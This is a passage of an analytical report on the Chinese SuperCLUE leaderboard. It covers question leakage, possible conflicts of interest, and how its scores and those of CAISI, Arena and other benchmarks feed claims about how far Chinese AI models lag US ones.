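Lei Jing, writing for the Chinese outlet AIX财经 in *大模型榜单，能不能信？* (2026), quotes a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology on how developers train models to score well on benchmarks. They can train on the original questions, perhaps with the numbers changed, or work out which skills the questions test and generate large amounts of similar material. The article is about benchmarks in general and doesn't accuse anyone of doing either on SuperCLUE.

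Keeping the questions unpublished until a round is over, as CLUE planned at launch, makes the first method harder but does little against the second, because the team publishes its categories and some sample questions. Questions can also leak when the team tests a model through a company's online service, because they pass through the company's servers. The team seems to have given Qwen4-Max and Hy4 the same November test as their predecessors, so Alibaba and Tencent could in principle have kept the questions, though there's no evidence that they did.

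LLMEval-Fair, a rival Chinese test from researchers at Fudan University, has a stronger defence. It keeps a private bank of about 220,000 graduate-level questions and draws an unseen set for each run, so a company that recorded one set would learn very little about the next. However, models answer different questions, which adds some luck to the comparison. The method also suits exam questions better than agentic coding, where writing even a few hundred good tasks is a lot of work.

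Both approaches make the results hard to check. On the GitHub page of CLUEbenchmark, the account that hosts SuperCLUE, one user asked in November 2023 how to get from the figures in the paper to those on the leaderboard. Another asked in January 2024 for sample code to run the automatic evaluation on a model. Both requests were still open in June 2024.

If the team published an old edition in full, outsiders could rerun the models and the judges on it, and the current questions could stay secret. Even without the questions, individual answers and grades would show how often two models fail the same tasks.

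### Commercial interests

CLUE has invited developers to apply for testing since the first edition, and the 2023 paper ends with a plan to "provide evaluation services". The paper doesn't say whether the team would charge for them. If it did, the companies in the ranking could also be its customers, and it would matter whether they could see sample questions, ask for a second run or hold back a bad result. Neither the paper nor 快科技's 2026 reports mention fees, clients or outside funding, so this conflict of interest is only a possibility, which readers could ask the team about.

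Lei Jing criticizes SuperCLUE by name only mildly. Her article groups it with LiveBench as a relatively neutral independent test, but adds that such platforms set their own weights and scoring rules and offer limited transparency. This seems fair, since the July weights are public but the press reports omit the judges and the number of questions.

Other leaderboards have drawn much harsher criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Lei Jing summarises, found that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 and published only the best result. The version Meta entered ranked second, while the one developers could download ranked 32nd. Alter adds that the company behind Chatbot Arena raised money in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and that Surge AI, one of its fiercest critics, sells expert evaluation to the laboratories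 whose models it ranks. None of this is evidence about SuperCLUE, but Meta's case shows why the exact version of a model matters.

法治日报 (Legal Daily) reported in *市场监管总局新规征意见* (2026) that China's State Administration for Market Regulation had published draft guidance on rankings of all kinds, listing 33 prohibited practices. Publishers could not charge for a ranking or keep the weights of an algorithmic ranking secret, and they would have to label paid rankings as paid. The guidance isn't specific to AI and creates no new binding duties, so it may change little for SuperCLUE.

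The draft would also require companies that quote rankings to give the publisher, date, scope and data source, and would bar them from picking a tiny category in order to claim first place. A reader can ask for the same details now. Hy4's first place in precise instruction following, for example, was among Chinese models only.

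## How the results are used in arguments about China's AI progress

### Who cites SuperCLUE, and for what

Chinese companies and technology media mostly cite SuperCLUE to show that a model has reached the top. 快科技's headline on the November 2026 scores says, in translation, that Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and Kimi "tied for first". The article explains that the tie was among Chinese models but gives no foreign scores, so its readers don't learn that Gemini was ahead. The headline's term 中文大模型 is also ambiguous, since it can mean models from China or models that work in Chinese, which would include Gemini.

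天天值得买 similarly cited Doubao's small gap to third place in the March edition as proof that the model had entered the "global first tier". SenseTime also publicised its narrow lead over GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

Jeffrey Ding has used the results mainly to judge how far Chinese models are from the US frontier. In ChinAI, his first takeaway from the April 2024 report was that a significant gap remained "even for prompts and outputs in Chinese". A test in Chinese should favour companies that build their models for Chinese users, so if those companies trail on it, they probably trail elsewhere too. A Chinese lead on the test wouldn't support the opposite conclusion, because a home advantage could explain it. The argument's main weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo, the winner, was also one of the judges.

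Ding's ChinAI issue on the October 2024 report had a more upbeat headline, about Chinese open-source models leading foreign ones. Ding is more careful in the text, which describes the shrinking gap, notes in brackets that the tasks are in Chinese, and then explains that o1 had widened the gap again.

Ding has also used SuperCLUE as evidence about priorities. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that the GitHub page for the team's safety leaderboard, launched in September 2023, had not changed since January 2024. Meanwhile, the team was updating its other leaderboards roughly every week.

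Sunny Cheung's article for the Jamestown Foundation uses the October 2024 report to question the idea of a single AI leader. Cheung treats the report's claim that Chinese open-source models lead the world as an example of the risks of measuring "leadership" at all. In Cheung's account, US companies use enormous computing power to pursue the most capable models, while Chinese companies concentrate on cheap models that can spread through industry. China therefore has a good case for leadership in everyday use but a poor one in advanced reasoning.

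The October scores support the general point, since Chinese models were almost level in humanities and far behind on hard tasks. They can't support the claim about everyday use, because SuperCLUE measures how well models do tasks, not how many carmakers or hospitals use them. Cheung's evidence on cost is also weak, because it comes from Kai-Fu Lee, who said that his own company, 01.AI, had beaten GPT-4 after spending just over $3 million on pre-training.

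Cheung criticises the report for overlooking adaptability, creativity and "cross-cultural functionality", but doesn't explain how to test them. The article's summary says that Chinese open-source models outperform Western ones, but omits that the test was in Chinese. The article also treats 60 points as above average because most models get 55–60. That range appears to come from the 2023 multiple-choice questions, which are irrelevant to a score from October 2024.

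The Jamestown article is a rare example of a policy publication that relies on SuperCLUE. Citations of the leaderboard in official testimony are hard to find, perhaps because US officials can use their own government's tests.

### From Chinese-language scores to general capability

Many claims based on SuperCLUE are about AI in general. The results support these claims only if Chinese and foreign models would rank similarly in other languages, with gaps of similar size, and if the test covers what people mean by general capability.

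Fairly good evidence supports SuperCLUE's ranking of models. Its 2026 categories depend much less on knowledge of Chinese than the original ones did, and its 2024 scores correlated strongly with Chatbot Arena votes.

Independent testing in Chinese also found that US models had an advantage in reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and US models for the University of Hong Kong in *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*. OpenAI's GPT series led on problems that combine text and images, though Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) was competitive. GPT-5 (Thinking) and Gemini 2.5 Pro led on Olympiad-level problems.

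The size of the gap is much less certain, and a high correlation across many models doesn't establish it. Suppose half the models are Chinese, the two groups are equally good, and scores on a neutral test have a standard deviation of 10 points. If Chinese prompts then added three points to every Chinese model's score, the correlation with the neutral test would still be about 0.99, even though three points is more than the entire gap in August 2024.

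The weakest assumption is that SuperCLUE covers enough to measure overall ability. The November 2026 total, for example, leaves out images and cybersecurity. If foreign models lead on SuperCLUE, that is decent evidence that they lead in general reasoning, but near-equal scores are weak evidence that Chinese and foreign models are nearly equal overall.

### From a small gap to a short lag

People often read a gap of a point or two as a lag of a few weeks. A lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, so on a fixed test

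$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{\text{point gap}}{\text{points the leader gains per month}}$$

SuperCLUE supplies the top of this fraction but not the bottom, because the questions change between editions.

The best argument for a short lag is that models now improve very fast. Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points more in November than Qwen3.8-Max-0902, which apparently dates from 2 September. At that rate, about seven points a month, the six-point gap of October 2024 would amount to a lag of less than a month. But this was one company's gain on one test, and some of it came from fixing timeouts. It also doesn't show how fast the leading foreign model was improving.

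The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, estimates the lag directly. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. The method borrows from exam scoring. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew trend lines through the best US and Chinese models over time.

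On the resulting scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. DeepSeek's closest match was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The scores on individual benchmarks show that a gap in points is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time. DeepSeek equalled GPT-5.5 on one student mathematics competition and was 6 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 34 points behind on PortBench, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, and 39 behind on a cybersecurity test (partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks). The unweighted average gap is 3.4 points across the five science and mathematics tests and 14.4 across all nine tests in the comparison.

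The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures show V4 Pro performing as well as models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible, but the estimate applies to the Chinese frontier as of April 2026. By July, V4 Pro ranked fifth among Chinese models on SuperCLUE, seven points behind Qwen3.8-Max.

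### From an open-weight lead to an overall lead

People can easily shorten "Chinese open-weight models lead the world" to "Chinese models lead the world." In mid-2024 the shorter claim would have been only slightly misleading, because the best open-weight model scored nearly as high as the best closed one. The gap in their Arena scores was only 7 points in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

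By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Zhipu's GLM-5 by 49 points. An open-weight ranking leaves out the strongest US models because their developers don't release the weights. It can also leave out China's best model. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese model on Arena that month, scored 10 points more than GLM-5, the top open-weight model. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found that Chinese companies were at the open-weight frontier but that their best model was still behind the leading US ones.

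An open-weight lead is better evidence of which models developers choose. Wang Lingyi's *别再问追没追上* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models accounted for about 41% of open-model downloads over the past year. Alter adds that Chinese models processed about 4.5 times as much text as US ones in one week of October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Wang writes that ChatGPT was still far ahead among consumers worldwide.

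### Why other tests give different answers

Chinese models have some of their weakest results on Surge AI's tests of professional work. On the law test in *DAYJOB*, a family of benchmarks for long office tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 5.6% and Kimi K3 scored 1.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 13.8%, although its Gemini 4 Argon scored 5.9%, almost the same as Qwen.

| Measure | Date | Language | Tasks | Result |
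| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperCLUE | November 2026 | Chinese | Coding, reasoning, long inputs, instructions, hallucination | Gemini first; best Chinese total 61.61 |
| Stanford HAI, using Arena | March 2026 | Any the user chooses | Users vote on answers to their own prompts | US lead of 39 points, or 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Mostly English | Cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
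| Jiang and colleagues | Models released up to September 2025 | Chinese | Image-and-text and Olympiad-level reasoning | Clear US advantage |
| Surge AI, law test | November 2026 | English | Long legal assignments | Gemini 4 Carbon 13.8%, Qwen 3.8 Max 5.6% |

The 2.7% can't be read like SuperCLUE's relative gap, because Arena scores have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though users' preferences hadn't changed. The 39-point difference is more informative, because it means users would choose the US model in about 56% of votes between the two. By early September, IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by only 18 points, which corresponds to about 53% of votes.

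Stanford HAI concludes from the Arena scores that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". The Chinese business daily Yicai (第一财经) quoted this in *中国大模型进化* (2026), but warned that this didn't mean the countries were equal in every area.

An almost even vote and an eight-month lag can both be right. Users often ask questions that both models answer well, so the vote is close even if one model is much better at difficult tasks. CAISI's set includes many tasks that the weaker model can't finish. The two comparisons also used different Chinese models. Wang, drawing mostly on user reports, similarly describes Chinese models as close to parity in ordinary Chinese conversation but one to two years from catching up on complex, long-running coding work.

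#### Do US-made tests disadvantage Chinese models?

Alter makes a good case that Surge AI's results overstate the gap. GLM and Hunyuan, like Kimi, ran in a third-party coding tool, while the Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran in their own companies' tools. The Kimi model Surge tested was K3, which is older than the K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released in October. The healthcare tasks cover payment and compliance rules, which differ between countries, so a model trained mainly for Chinese users could fail them without being bad at medical work in China.

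Alter also points out that the healthcare test has only 65 tasks, so the difference between 0.4% and 2% is about one task. This makes it hard to rank Chinese models against each other, but the small number of tasks can't explain the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (24.7%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (2%), which is roughly 15 tasks.

CAISI ran every model with the same agent software, which avoids the problem of unequal tools. But in enraged_camel's Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter called ollin noted that two of the widest gaps were on CAISI's own tests. A sceptic could therefore argue that US models do best on tests only the US government can run. However, the gap was also 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that CAISI didn't write. Its questions are not public, so another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's model does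 better on familiar tests than on unseen ones.

Chinese models can do well on American-made tests. On Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, another legal test from a US company, Kimi K3 came second with 14.9%, behind Claude Opus 5 and well ahead of GPT-5.5 at 4.1%. The same Kimi model got 1.7% on Surge's law test. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score for banking support, 59.8%, though its lead over Gemini 4 Argon was well within the margin of error. The choice of tasks and grading can evidently matter as much as the country where the test was made. Running US and Chinese models on Chinese office work, each in its own company's tools, would be a better check for bias than arguing further about existing scores.

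### How to cite a SuperCLUE result

A citation needs five details:

1. **Edition:** Give the month and year, and say if the team added the model later.
2. **Language:** Say that the prompts were in Chinese.
3. **Models:** Name the exact versions on both sides, and check that the ranking included foreign models.
4. **Gap:** Say whether it is in points or as a percentage of the leader's score, and measure it from first place.
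5. **Category:** Say whether the figure is the total score, one category or a separate ranking, such as the one for open-weight models.

On the Hard tasks in SuperCLUE's October 2024 edition, which used Chinese prompts, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09, a gap of 13.80 points or 21.3%. "China is 21% behind in AI" would be a bad summary of these results. Press coverage of the November 2026 results leaves out Gemini's total, so it supports only a statement about rank.
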